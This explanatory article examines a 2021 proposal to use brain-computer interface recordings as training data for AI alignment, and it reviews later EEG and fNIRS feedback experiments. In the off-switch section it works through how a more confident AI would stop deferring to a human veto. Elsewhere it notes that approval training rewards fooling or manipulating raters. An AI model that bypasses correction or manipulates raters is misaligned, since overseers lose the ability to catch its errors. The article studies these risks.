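# Using brain-computer interfaces to collect better data for AI alignment

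## What the 2021 post proposes

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and passes it to a computer. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act on what people want, and it usually relies on written answers, ratings and choices between outputs. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 November 2021, the philosopher Robert Long, writing as Robbo, proposed adding brain recordings to this data. He suggested that recording people's brain activity while they answer questions or judge an AI's work could teach the AI more about what they think and value than their words and clicks alone.

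Long sketched ways that BCIs might supply more or better data, most of them from conversations with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Several people in AI safety had suggested the idea to him, but hardly anyone had written down how it would work. In August 2021, the pseudonymous essayist niplav had looked for a path from BCIs to safe AI and found none described in enough detail (*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, 2021).

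### What the devices record

Suppose a manager asks an AI for help telling an employee that he did not get a promotion, and a rater compares two of the AI's answers. Answer A gives the news in the first line, while Answer B is warm but never quite states it. The rater reads both in about a minute and clicks on A. A BCI would give the AI's developers a record of the rater's brain activity during that minute in addition to the click, though what the record contains depends heavily on the device.

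Long compares devices on invasiveness (whether someone has to open the skull), resolution in space and time, and scale (how much of the brain the device records from). He draws on a review, *Progress in Brain Computer Interface* (2021). The table combines more recent comparisons from *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) and *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026).

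| Method | What it picks up | Invasiveness | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity, at electrodes on the scalp | None | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Broad, mainly the cortex (the brain's outer layer) |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen, by infrared light through the skull | None | Centimetres | Tenths of a second, on a signal that lags by seconds | Near the surface, usually a few regions |
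| fMRI | Blood oxygen, in a magnetic scanner | None | Millimetres | Seconds, with the same lag | Whole brain, including deep structures |
| ECoG | Electrical activity, at electrodes on the brain's surface | Surgery | Millimetres | Under a millisecond | The area under the electrodes |
| Microelectrodes | Electrical activity, at electrodes inside brain tissue | Surgery | Single neurons | Fine enough to catch one neuron firing | A very small volume |

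An EEG cap would time the rater's reaction to an evasive phrase in answer B to within milliseconds, but it couldn't locate the reaction precisely in her brain because the skull and scalp blur the signal. An fMRI scanner would locate the reaction more precisely but time it poorly, because it measures a blood response that lags behind the neural activity. Jain and colleagues put the peak of that response at 3 to 6 seconds after the activity, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 6 to 8. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, she would have read another dozen to thirty words by then. fNIRS has the same lag and coarser resolution, but the equipment is portable and tolerates movement, so she could stay at her desk instead of lying in a scanner.

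Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of these recordings at about 100 times that of scalp EEG. Long gives the example of Neuralink's April 2021 demonstration, in which a macaque played Pong using an implant with 1,024 electrodes. He lists cost, surgical risk and the body's eventual rejection of the device as drawbacks, and few raters would volunteer for an implant.

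In the post, Long had asked Steven Byrnes for help with the neuroscience, and Byrnes made two corrections in the comments, both of which Long accepted. Byrnes thought "coverage" would be a better word than "scale", because a team that recorded 100,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre and ignored the rest of the brain would still call it a large-scale recording. He also objected that the post seemed to count ECoG among the methods that record individual neurons. Recording individual neurons requires surgery, and so does ECoG, but ECoG is essentially EEG with the electrodes moved to the brain's surface, and it resolves a few millimetres at best. Jain and colleagues' figures support his objection, since they show that ECoG electrodes register the combined activity of roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons.

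### Enhancement, merge and alignment aid

Long distinguishes three roles that BCIs might play in how AI turns out, and credits the scheme to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Under *enhancement*, BCIs give people new senses or better cognition, which would help alignment indirectly by making alignment researchers smarter. Under *merge*, humans and AI systems join more radically. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued for this, but Long could not work out what merging would involve and found the idea unpopular among safety researchers. It has since attracted funding. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a BCI startup, in a round of about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). TechInformed names Altman as a co-founder.

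Long focuses on *alignment aid*, which means using BCI data to improve alignment techniques directly. Borg and Sandberg's version of this category covered only learning human values more accurately, and Long widened it to include other techniques.

The roles need different hardware. Enhancement and merging put something into the brain, such as a new sense or an AI's output, so the device must write as well as read. In alignment aid, the AI is the one learning, so the device only has to record the rater's brain activity while she reads two answers on a screen. Long therefore thought that existing non-invasive BCIs might be enough for alignment aid, whereas serious enhancement or merging would need breakthroughs in implantation and materials.

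The first of his two claims for the data concerns quantity. He argues that AI models need a great deal of data, and that a person's sentences provide far less information than the same sentences together with a record of what was going on in the person's head. The rater's click carries at most one bit, while a cap with 32 electrodes, each sampled 250 times a second, would produce 480,000 numbers in her minute of reading. It is unclear how many of those numbers would mean anything, and Hubinger urged Long to estimate this.

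Long makes a more ambitious claim about data quality, arguing that with detailed data about how people think, developers could train a model to think about a sentence as a person does, as well as to produce it. This addresses an old worry in alignment that a model will match human outputs while relying on concepts no human uses. For example, a model could learn to predict the rater's clicks quite well by preferring short answers, without ever acquiring her idea of candour. Brain data can prevent this only if the recording contains some information about how she reached her choice, which a larger file does not guarantee. Long does not argue that a scalp recording would contain that much.

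### Imitative amplification

Two of Long's three uses build on training schemes that Hubinger (2020) compares in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In amplification, a human *H* answers a question and can consult a model *M* while doing so. Hubinger calls this procedure Amp(*M*). In *imitative* amplification, developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), give the improved *M* back to the human, and repeat.

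In the example, the rater receives the manager's question, asks the current model for help, gets drafts A and B, weighs them and writes a final answer close to A. The next version of the model learns to produce her final answer from the question alone, and she then tackles harder questions with that version's help. With unlimited data and perfect training, the process would converge on what Hubinger describes as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Such a tree is attractive because people direct all of its work. Hubinger writes that whether training this way is practical depends partly on whether imitation gives a rich enough signal for a model to learn from few examples. Brain data might make the signal richer, and Long describes two ways to use it.

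One is to make the recording part of what the model must predict. The question goes in as before, and out come the rater's answer and some portion of her EEG. Training would then minimise a sum such as

*L* = *L*(text) + λ · *L*(brain),

where *L*(text) measures how far the model's answer is from hers, *L*(brain) how far its predicted brain activity is from the recording, and λ how much the second error counts. The formula is only one way to write the idea down. A model that reached her sentence by an inhuman route would, with luck, do badly on the brain term. But nothing forces a model to use the same internal route for both predictions, and it could learn them side by side. Long suspects that imitating everything a BCI puts out would be too difficult, and unnecessary. One reader added in the comments that imitation might work on raw signals, so that nobody would first have to establish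 what feeling each signal stands for.

Alternatively, the model could receive the rater's EEG as an input along with the question, and predict only her sentences. The brain data would then serve as a hint about how she arrived at the answer. In conversation with Long, Hubinger called this variant "a little bit tricky" because machine learning does not usually work like that and someone would have to devise a way of getting the recording to the model. The finished model would also have to answer managers' questions without an input it had relied on in training, since the EEG exists only while the rater wears the cap.

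### Approval signals

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and *approval-based* amplification takes advantage of this. In Hubinger's definition, it replaces imitation with approval, so *M* learns to give the answers that Amp(*M*), the human with the model's help, approves of most. The rater reads answers A and B, consults the model if she likes, and marks which she approves of, without writing anything herself.

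In *debate*, developers train a model to win arguments against a copy of itself before a human judge. Hubinger calls the copies Alice and Bob. Alice might defend answer A and Bob answer B, each can attack the other's case, and the judge's verdict decides who gets the reward. The hope is that honest and helpful advice wins most often. Debate resembles the self-play that produced strong Go programs, but a Go program can play itself without a human judge. Hubinger notes that needing one sharply limits the training data, so the model has to learn more from each verdict.

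Long would add the BCI here. In either scheme, the model normally receives the rater's approval as a yes or a no. Recording her reactions with a BCI could provide more information about what she thinks and feels, and so a more informative loss. Developers cannot use raw EEG directly, because they need to know which patterns mean approval. Long calls working this out "grounding" the signal. They might first record the rater while she reads answers and reports how she feels about them, then train a decoder (a model that predicts a mental state from brain activity) to match recordings to reports. The decoder would then run while she judged new answers, and its output would be used in training. It might show that she agreed with Bob until his third paragraph, which her click would not reveal. Long expects grounding to be difficult because human reactions are varied and complex.

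Hubinger warns that training on approval gives the model an incentive to fool the human into approving. A richer signal does not remove that incentive. If answer B is so charming that the rater doesn't notice it never delivers the news, a good decoder will still detect that she likes it.

Byrnes suggested in the comments that a BCI could measure more than approval. An answer might score 4 out of 10 on approval, 6 on cringiness, 1 on grossness, 7 on funniness and 2 on excitement. Byrnes wrote that these reactions are "definitely there in the brain", but that nobody can introspect along fifteen axes simultaneously. One ten-point rating carries at most 3.3 bits. Fifteen could carry nearly 50 if the scales were independent, but disgust and approval surely are not.

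Byrnes named the insula, the cingulate cortex and the amygdala as likely sources of the signals, and noted that they lie rather deep in the brain. fNIRS does not reach that far and EEG localises poorly, so the devices that are practical for a rater at a desk are poorly suited to measuring his scales. He wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions might work better. Long asked whether one would calibrate a person's cringe signal, then disgust, then amusement, against stimuli and self-reports. Byrnes thought that sounded about right. He said different reactions should in principle project to different structures below the cortex, but he was unsure how it would go in practice and had no opinion on whether fifteen axes would help alignment more than one.

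### Value learning

Value learning means inferring what people value from data about them, so that an AI can act on those values. Long reports that people usually bring up this use when discussing BCIs and alignment, though it is the one he can say least about.

The model is trained on evidence about a person: the situations she faced, what she said and what she chose. From this it learns an approximate value function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much she would want them. But many value functions fit the same behaviour. The rater's click on A is consistent with valuing honesty, with disliking long answers, and with wanting to finish and go to lunch. More clicks rule out some of these explanations, but slowly. Long hopes that neural data would rule out some of the value functions that fit both her words and her behaviour. Suppose that her EEG shifted every time answer B evaded the point,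 but stayed flat through passages that were merely long. That would be evidence against the hypothesis that she chose A because she dislikes long answers, provided that someone had established what the shift meant.

Long says the extra information might help whether or not anyone could "read" value representations directly. But he had no detailed account of how the brain represents value or what current value-learning methods could do with a recording, and he lists this among the main questions for further work.

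### What the post leaves open

Long did not know what resolution or coverage any of these uses would need, or how much more useful they would become as the devices improved. The requirements probably differ between uses. A coarse signal might be enough for a single approval score, while training a model to think like a person seems to require a much more detailed one.

Long was also unsure that a BCI would beat a better questionnaire. Developers could ask the rater to score each answer from 1 to 10, which would give a finer signal than a click at almost no extra cost. A decoder trained on those scores would have to offer something they do not, perhaps a reading for every sentence without interrupting the rater. Video of the rater's face and posture, pupil dilation, heart rate and skin conductance are other alternatives that need no brain recording. The safety researchers Long spoke to knew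 of no work using even those. Language alone still had much left to explore and was cheaper.

Long suspected that many of these questions could be answered only by experiment. He called for toy studies with EEG or fNIRS, from which he expected researchers to learn a lot despite the devices' limits, but warned that even a toy study would be "rather expensive" because of the hardware. Cost looks like less of an obstacle now. Jain and colleagues rate both methods as low-cost and list several consumer EEG headsets that BCI researchers frequently use, and researchers have since run the kind of experiments Long wanted.

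## Arguments about whether brain data would help

### What thirty minutes of recording yields

In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, Long relayed Hubinger's question about how much meaningful data 30 minutes with a BCI would yield compared with 30 minutes of typing. Neither gave a figure, but a rough estimate is possible.

As a baseline, a rater typing 40 words a minute produces about 7,000 characters in half an hour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the classic estimate that each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable. By that estimate, the rater produces roughly 7,000 bits.

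In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to tell from EEG whether people were satisfied with an AI-generated image. Their cap had 64 channels, each sampled 1,000 times a second. At 16 bits a sample, half an hour of recording with this cap would produce 1.8 billion bits, about 260,000 times as many as the rater types.

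Hardly any of those bits concern her opinion. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same signal, consecutive samples barely differ, and every blink adds a large disturbance. Electrodes inside the skull also have this problem. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes animal experiments in which the signals from fidgets unrelated to the task were far larger than the signals about the task.

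A better measure is what a decoder gets out. The best one in the EEG study matched people's ratings 80.7% of the time. If both ratings are equally common and the decoder errs equally often in each direction, each judgment yields

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.29 bits, with *p* = 0.807.

Each trial lasted 28 seconds, so half an hour allows 64 judgments. The decoder extracts about 19 bits from those judgments, compared with 64 bits from pressing a button 64 times.

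The recording contains at least the 19 bits this decoder extracted and may contain more, because processing a recording can lose information about a judgment but cannot add any. Rounding the decoder's output to yes or no also discards its degree of confidence. However, even a perfect decoder of this judgment would yield at most 64 bits, because the answer is always yes or no. If the rater presses the button anyway, the decoder's 19 bits mostly repeat what the developers already have.

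Decoding her reaction to every sentence would add to what the button records. At four words a second and twenty words a sentence, she finishes a sentence every five seconds, so a decoder of the same accuracy would make 360 readings and extract about 105 bits. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the 360 reactions as independent and assumes that a passing reaction to one sentence is as easy to decode as a verdict on a whole picture. The 80.7% accuracy also comes from clear-cut cases, since the researchers asked for each rating twice and dropped the trials where the two ratings differed.

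In *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision*, an undated essay he labels speculative, Strasser guesses that 30 minutes would yield 100 to 1,000 informative bits about a person's tastes. He does not derive the range, but even its upper end is well below the 7,000 bits from typing.

### The limit of ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister argue that people process information slowly, whatever device they use. They collected measurements of typing, speech, video games and memory contests, and most were within a few multiples of 10 bits a second. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second. From these measurements they predict that Elon Musk would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

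Current devices do worse than that, and they are slower than the hand for deliberate input to a computer. Zheng and Meister estimate that an implant that decodes imagined handwriting transmits 1.5 bits a second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a non-invasive BCI.

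But Long's rater is not trying to tell the AI anything through the cap. Long hopes to capture signals such as her hesitation over answer B, which Zheng and Meister would exclude from their limit. They count only differences that change the outcome of a task, so they leave out how hard a typist strikes the keys, as well as her yawns and blinks. The limit also doesn't apply to what electrodes can pick up, since Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose objection appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That leaves plenty of information in the brain, though most of the information used to control the rater's posture has no bearing on her values.

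In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes between what a device can record, what a decoder can extract from the recording, and what a person would confirm as her own view. He compares a high-bandwidth BCI to a side-channel probe, a tool that learns about a system from signals the system was not meant to send. Such a BCI might pick up an emotion or preference before it becomes "a position that the user is willing to express publicly".

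Developers could ask the rater to confirm each decoded reaction, but then they could again collect data only as fast as she can answer questions. Without her confirmation, they would be training the AI on reactions that she might reject. For example, the bluntness of answer A irritated her, but she may still think it was right to be blunt.

### Whether better hardware would change this

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies and found that the number of neurons researchers could record simultaneously had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. They expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that they were largely right, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons, but that whole-brain recording has not made comparable progress.

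Sumner Norman, who develops BCIs, extended the trend to whole brains in a comment on a 2023 workshop. Starting from 10,000 neurons, which he called optimistic, he estimated 2030 for the mouse and 2104 for the human. These dates do not follow from his figures. A mouse brain has about 10⁸ neurons, 10,000 times the starting number, and reaching that takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or 98 years. A human brain has about 10¹¹, which takes 23.3 doublings, or 172 years. The 74-year gap between his dates is correct for a thousandfold increase, so the error is in the mouse date.

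The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports several shorter estimates based on updated data and different statistical models.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to a whole mouse brain | Years to a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording's 2011 survey | 98 | 172 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later update | 80 | 140 |
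| 4.5 years | A model that gives recent, larger recordings more weight | 60 | 105 |
| 3.6 years | A model in which progress accelerates, held at its 2021 rate | 48 | 84 |

If progress kept accelerating, the last row would be too slow. Optical methods are also improving faster than electrodes and are approaching a million neurons, according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), but they rely on animals genetically engineered so that their neurons fluoresce.

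None of this will be available to raters soon. Norman expected human implants to have hundreds to thousands of channels over the next five years, with about one neuron per electrode. He also noted that a Utah array, a common research implant, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first recipient of its implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to speak in real time. Healthy raters lack her strong medical reason to accept the surgery. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that the safety evidence still comes from small groups of patients with incomplete long-term follow-up.

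Recording more neurons may not help much to decode a simple judgment. Urai and colleagues cite a monkey experiment in which a decoder that used only the strongest shared pattern of activity predicted the animal's choice almost as well as one that used the whole recording. Long has the more ambitious hope of training a model to think as people do, which presumably requires much more than one pattern. The slow growth in recording capacity is a serious obstacle to that use.

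### Decoders that learn from reports

A decoder trained on people's reports can learn the errors in them. The decoder in the EEG study learned from button presses, so its 80.7% score measures agreement with those presses. If some presses didn't match how people felt, a decoder with a perfect score would reproduce those errors. Whether this defeats the purpose of looking past what people say depends on what kind of errors they make.

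Suppose the rater presses the wrong button on 100 of 1,000 answers, at random, because the buttons are close together. A decoder trained on all 1,000 can still learn what her approval looks like from the other 900, because the slips follow no pattern. Suppose it reads her true reaction correctly 81% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers. It will disagree with about 250 of her clicks, of which about 80 are slips. Among the 750 clicks it agrees with, only about 20 are slips. Developers should not let the decoder overrule her, because she is right in about two out of three disagreements. But they could ask her again about the quarter of her answers where the decoder disagrees.

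Now suppose all 100 errors are flattering answers that she approved of at the time but would have marked down on reflection. The decoder then has 100 examples in which pleasure at flattery counts as approval, and it will repeat the mistake. Collecting more brain data labelled this way would not correct it.

Developers might get around this by calibrating the decoder on cases where the rater's reports are trustworthy, then using it on cases where they are not. They could record her brain activity while she spots plain factual errors, which she has no reason to be polite about, then look for the same response when she reads something evasive but charming. This works only if the signal means the same thing in both settings. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) tests a version of this idea by applying decoders from controlled tasks to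 conversations with an AI. Strasser adds that brain signals drift between sessions, so developers would have to recalibrate the decoder regularly.

### Telling values from mistakes

Even a well-grounded approval signal captures only a person's reaction, while value learning aims to identify the values behind it. The simplest hope is that the brain stores how much a person values each outcome, and that a good enough BCI could read this. niplav thought it unlikely that the brain stores ultimate values separately from habits and intermediate goals in a form an AI could use, and cited a 2021 paper by the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv.

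Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons varies with the value a subject seems to place on an option, but they deny that this shows the brain scoring options on a common scale and picking the highest. People may instead learn directly what to do in a given situation, or follow rules of thumb, and an experimenter could still fit a value to each choice afterwards. If they are right, there may be no stored value function for a BCI to find. Long's weaker claim would still hold, because a recording could rule out some explanations of a choice. One commenter on his post suggested extracting people's inconsistent "proto-preferences" and then making them consistent, but expected this to require a much more detailed understanding of the brain.

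A harder problem is that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not reveal what she wants, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. They describe a person as a planner *p* that turns a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Different pairs of *p* and *R* can produce the same π. The rater who clicks on A might want candour and choose well, want evasiveness and choose badly every time, or want nothing and click by a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd ones are about as simple as any sensible one. Inferring *R* therefore requires assumptions about when people act on their preferences and when they err.

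Brain data could help because it is evidence about the planner as well as its output. For example, EEG shows a characteristic response when people notice that they have made an error. If that response followed the rater's click on B, it would be more likely that she had slipped than that she preferred evasive answers. This inference assumes that the response reflects a departure from what she wants, rather than surprise. Researchers can test that assumption on tasks where everyone agrees what an error is, but they have no such test for the cases that matter most. If the manager in the example keeps putting off the conversation with his employee, a recording might show his anxiety in great detail without settling whether avoiding it is something he values or a weakness he would like to overcome.

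### When better prediction weakens the off switch

Another commenter on Long's post warned that adding brain data to current AI designs could make them do things people don't want. His clearest example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a scheme in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being certain what they are. Such an AI has a reason to let her correct it or switch it off, because it can learn about her preferences from her intervention. The commenter argued that this reason disappears once the AI can predict her accurately.

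An example based on the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows how. An AI is considering an action worth either +10 or −10 to the rater. It believes with probability *p* that the action is good for her. It can act at once, or it can propose the action and let her decide whether to block it. If she blocks it, the result is 0. She usually knows what she wants but makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

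| AI's confidence that the action is good | Expected value of acting at once | Expected value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

If *p* is the AI's confidence that an action is good, acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring to the human is worth 10(*p* − 0.05). Deferring is worth more as long as the AI's doubt, 1 − *p*, is larger than the human's error rate of 5%. Brain data that raised the AI's confidence from 90% to 99% would reduce its doubt from 10% to 1%, so it would act without asking her.

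If the 99% is accurate, the rater is better off on average. But the AI may be confident and wrong, for instance because its decoder learned to count pleasure at flattery as approval. Her veto exists to catch that kind of error, and a wrongly confident AI would bypass it. Developers can avoid this by making deference a fixed requirement instead of something the AI derives from its uncertainty. They also don't need a CIRL agent to use Long's approval signals, which can be used to train an ordinary model to give better answers. The commenter wanted value-learning schemes that come with principled arguments that more data leads to better outcomes, and he did not want people to withhold data.

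### niplav's case against BCIs

Much of niplav's 2021 essay concerns devices that write to the brain or make a person part of a running AI system. An unaligned AI with write access could hijack its user. An AI merged with a human who can interfere with its goals has a reason to remove the human. And once AI surpasses people at most relevant tasks, the human becomes a bottleneck, so AI systems without a human outcompete merged ones. These arguments do not apply to a rater in an EEG cap. niplav says that hijacking is not a concern with read-only access, except that the AI would learn about human psychology more quickly. That exception matters somewhat, because a model that predicts what pleases the rater is also better equipped to manipulate her. The rater doesn't become a bottleneck either, since the finished model runs without her.

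People also remain a bottleneck when they cannot evaluate what they are asked to rate. If a rater cannot follow a long technical argument, a BCI cannot recover her judgment of whether it is sound, because she has not formed one. It might reveal that she is confused, which would be useful to know if she clicks "approve" anyway.

niplav's main objection does reach read-only devices. Whatever a person can do through a BCI, she can also do at a keyboard, including giving feedback to an AI. A BCI therefore offers a speed-up by a constant factor, and if it makes supervision twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain. For the quantity of data this seems right, and there is a cheaper way to double it, which is to hire twice as many raters. The argument is weaker against data that no keyboard could provide, such as reactions that the rater does not notice or could not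 report without losing her place.

niplav also raises opportunity cost, and proposes judging any alignment approach against interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. niplav doubts that BCIs would pass that test. Writing the essay still raised niplav's estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, though niplav attached little weight to the number.

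In an April 2023 forum comment, niplav added that alignment is mainly about making an AI's thinking "aimable at all", so that it pursues whatever goal its developers choose, and less about getting it to understand human values. An AI could know exactly what the rater wants and use that knowledge only to predict her, which is a strong objection to value learning as a complete solution. The objection is weaker against approval signals, because developers use them to shape what a model does, although a model can also learn to earn approval without sharing the rater's aims. It is weakest against Long's hope of training models to think in human ways, because that would change the thinking itself, but this use would also require the most from the recordings.

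## Experiments that use brain signals as feedback for AI

Before Long's post, researchers were already using error-related potentials, the EEG response to noticing a mistake, as yes-or-no feedback for AI. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had five people watch a program play simple grid games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. A decoder used their EEG to classify whether each move had seemed wrong to them. With a reward learned from these classifications, the program learned a maze 2.25 times as fast as it did from winning and losing alone. The researchers also trained a decoder on a game about catching a falling egg, where the right move is obvious, so they could label the recordings without asking anyone. That decoder could also detect people's reactions to the maze, though less accurately than one trained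 on the maze itself.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, replaced the yes-or-no signal with a graded one. The reward was higher when the decoder estimated a lower probability that the person had seen an error. They used it to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% for a detailed hand-written reward and none for a reward that covered only success and collisions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that similar feedback from nearly all of 12 people sped up learning, including feedback from some whose decoders were only moderately accurate.

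However, Kim and colleagues did not record people watching their robot arm, but replayed EEG from an existing dataset in which 12 people had watched a physical robot make errors. With this feedback, the arm took less direct paths than it did with the hand-written reward. The researchers attribute this to people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles, but the recordings cannot support that explanation because they contain no reactions to the arm's path.

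### Reading performance from blood flow

An error signal is useful for obvious mistakes, but approval comes in degrees. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University tried to decode finer grades of performance. They used fNIRS to record blood flow in the prefrontal cortex of 25 people who watched or controlled agents in three tasks: a robot arm placing a cube, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, an agent played well until the researchers' program made it play badly. The researchers then tested whether decoders could distinguish good play from bad, or separate good, mediocre and terrible play.

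The researchers scored the decoders by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The decoders averaged 0.67 for two classes and 0.46 for three on people who had also supplied training data, but did about as well as guessing on new people.

| Decoder tested on | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it was trained on | 0.79 | 0.75 |
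| Several people it was trained on | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Calibration used a fifth of the new person's data. Santaniello and colleagues report that it raised F1 scores by 17% for two classes and 41% for three, but these are relative gains on very low scores. Averaged over the six conditions, the three-class score rose from 0.29 to 0.41 and the two-class score rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a gain closer to 13% than 17%. If an F1 of 0.55 is treated as 55% accuracy, each judgment carries about 0.007 bits, and developers would need about 140 judgments to learn as much as they do from one button press.

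Even the scores for familiar people may be too high. The decoders read windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If the researchers split the windows at random, the test set contained near-copies of the training examples. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of analysis. An earlier report on the same tasks, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gave scores of 76.7% for two classes and 72.2% for three.

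A more basic problem is that the labels came from the researchers, not the participants. They measured how well the agent played, which the researchers knew because their own program had made it fail. Suppose someone watching the robot arm dislikes an efficient movement because it passes too close to the edge of the table. The movement is still labeled "optimal", so the decoder learns to treat her unease as noise. For the manager's question, this method would mean asking an expert which answer is better, then training a decoder to recover the expert's verdict from the rater's brain signals. The decoder might not even need the rater to form a verdict. In the worst condition, the robot jerked about and dropped or threw the block, so a decoder could have scored well by detecting surprise.

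### Training a robot with the decoded signal

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used such decoders to train a simulated robot arm, working with existing recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the arm. The arm learned partly by storing past moves and replaying them, and the researchers tried three ways of using the decoder's output for a stored move.

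The simplest way to use the verdict was to add it to the reward the arm had received for the move, but this made little or no difference. The researchers also used the verdict to adjust the move's action value, which is the arm's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it makes that move in that situation. This helped most, probably because the arm chooses its moves by their action values. Using the verdict to set replay priority, or how often the arm went back to the move while learning, helped modestly. The recordings were useful only if the arm received them early in training.

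The result for reward is surprising because Xu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both got their gains from using brain signals as reward. One possible explanation is that the Tufts arm used a training method that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at a different goal. The arm could therefore learn from its failures even when real successes were rare, so an extra reward would help less.

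To check that the gains came from the decoder, the researchers flipped its outputs at random with increasing probability. As the noise increased, the advantage over the baseline from adjusting action values shrank. Adding noise to the reward had almost no effect, as expected if the reward route wasn't helping. This is good evidence that the arm benefited from correct outputs and not just from the changes to its training method.

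This pattern is not evidence that the arm learned what people thought of its moves. It would also appear if a computer had judged the moves without any brain data, which was possible in this experiment because the researchers already had a label for every move. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not reflect participants' judgments. They also did not compare the brain signal with other kinds of human feedback, so it is unclear whether the signal would work better than having people press a button.

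### Refining images until the decoder reads approval

The EEG study of AI-generated images by Zhang and colleagues, from Shandong University, comes closer to Long's approval signal because its labels were people's own ratings. Ten people each rated 130 images. The researchers gave good evidence that their decoder was not simply detecting preparation to press a button. They used only EEG recorded at least 0.3 seconds before the press, and accuracy peaked one to two seconds before it. Removing the frontal electrodes reduced accuracy from 80.68% to 75.88%, while removing those over the areas that control movement made the least difference.

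The researchers then used the decoder in a loop. A person looks at an image while the decoder estimates the probability that she is satisfied. If the probability is at least 50%, the loop stops. Otherwise, a language model compares the image with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the image generator makes a new image, up to five times. With GPT-4o as the generator, people were satisfied with 64.76% of the first images and 92.38% of the final ones. With the weaker Stable Diffusion XL, satisfaction rose from 3.33% to 27.62%.

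These gains do not show how much the EEG contributed, because the final images also benefited from a critic and up to five further attempts. In one example, the request was for seven ice cubes and three coins, and the first image had the wrong number of ice cubes. The EEG could prompt another attempt but could not identify the error. The language model had to find the error itself, and might have done so without any EEG.

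A proper control would refine images without EEG, either a fixed number of times or whenever the language model found a fault. The paper doesn't report one in its main experiments or its appendix. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows that EEG guided the process, but a competent language model could produce the same trend without EEG.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. With the generator Seedream 4.0, people were dissatisfied with 41.9% of the first images. If the decoder had missed 19% of those cases, in line with its overall error rate, it would have accepted about 8% of all images while the person was still dissatisfied. The final satisfaction rate could then be at most 92%, but the paper reports 95.24%. The decoder may have recognised dissatisfaction better than satisfaction, or the difference may be due to the small sample of five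 judges. The appendix also gives a success rate of around 70–75% for the strongest generators, which matches neither the rate for the first images nor the rate for the refined ones.

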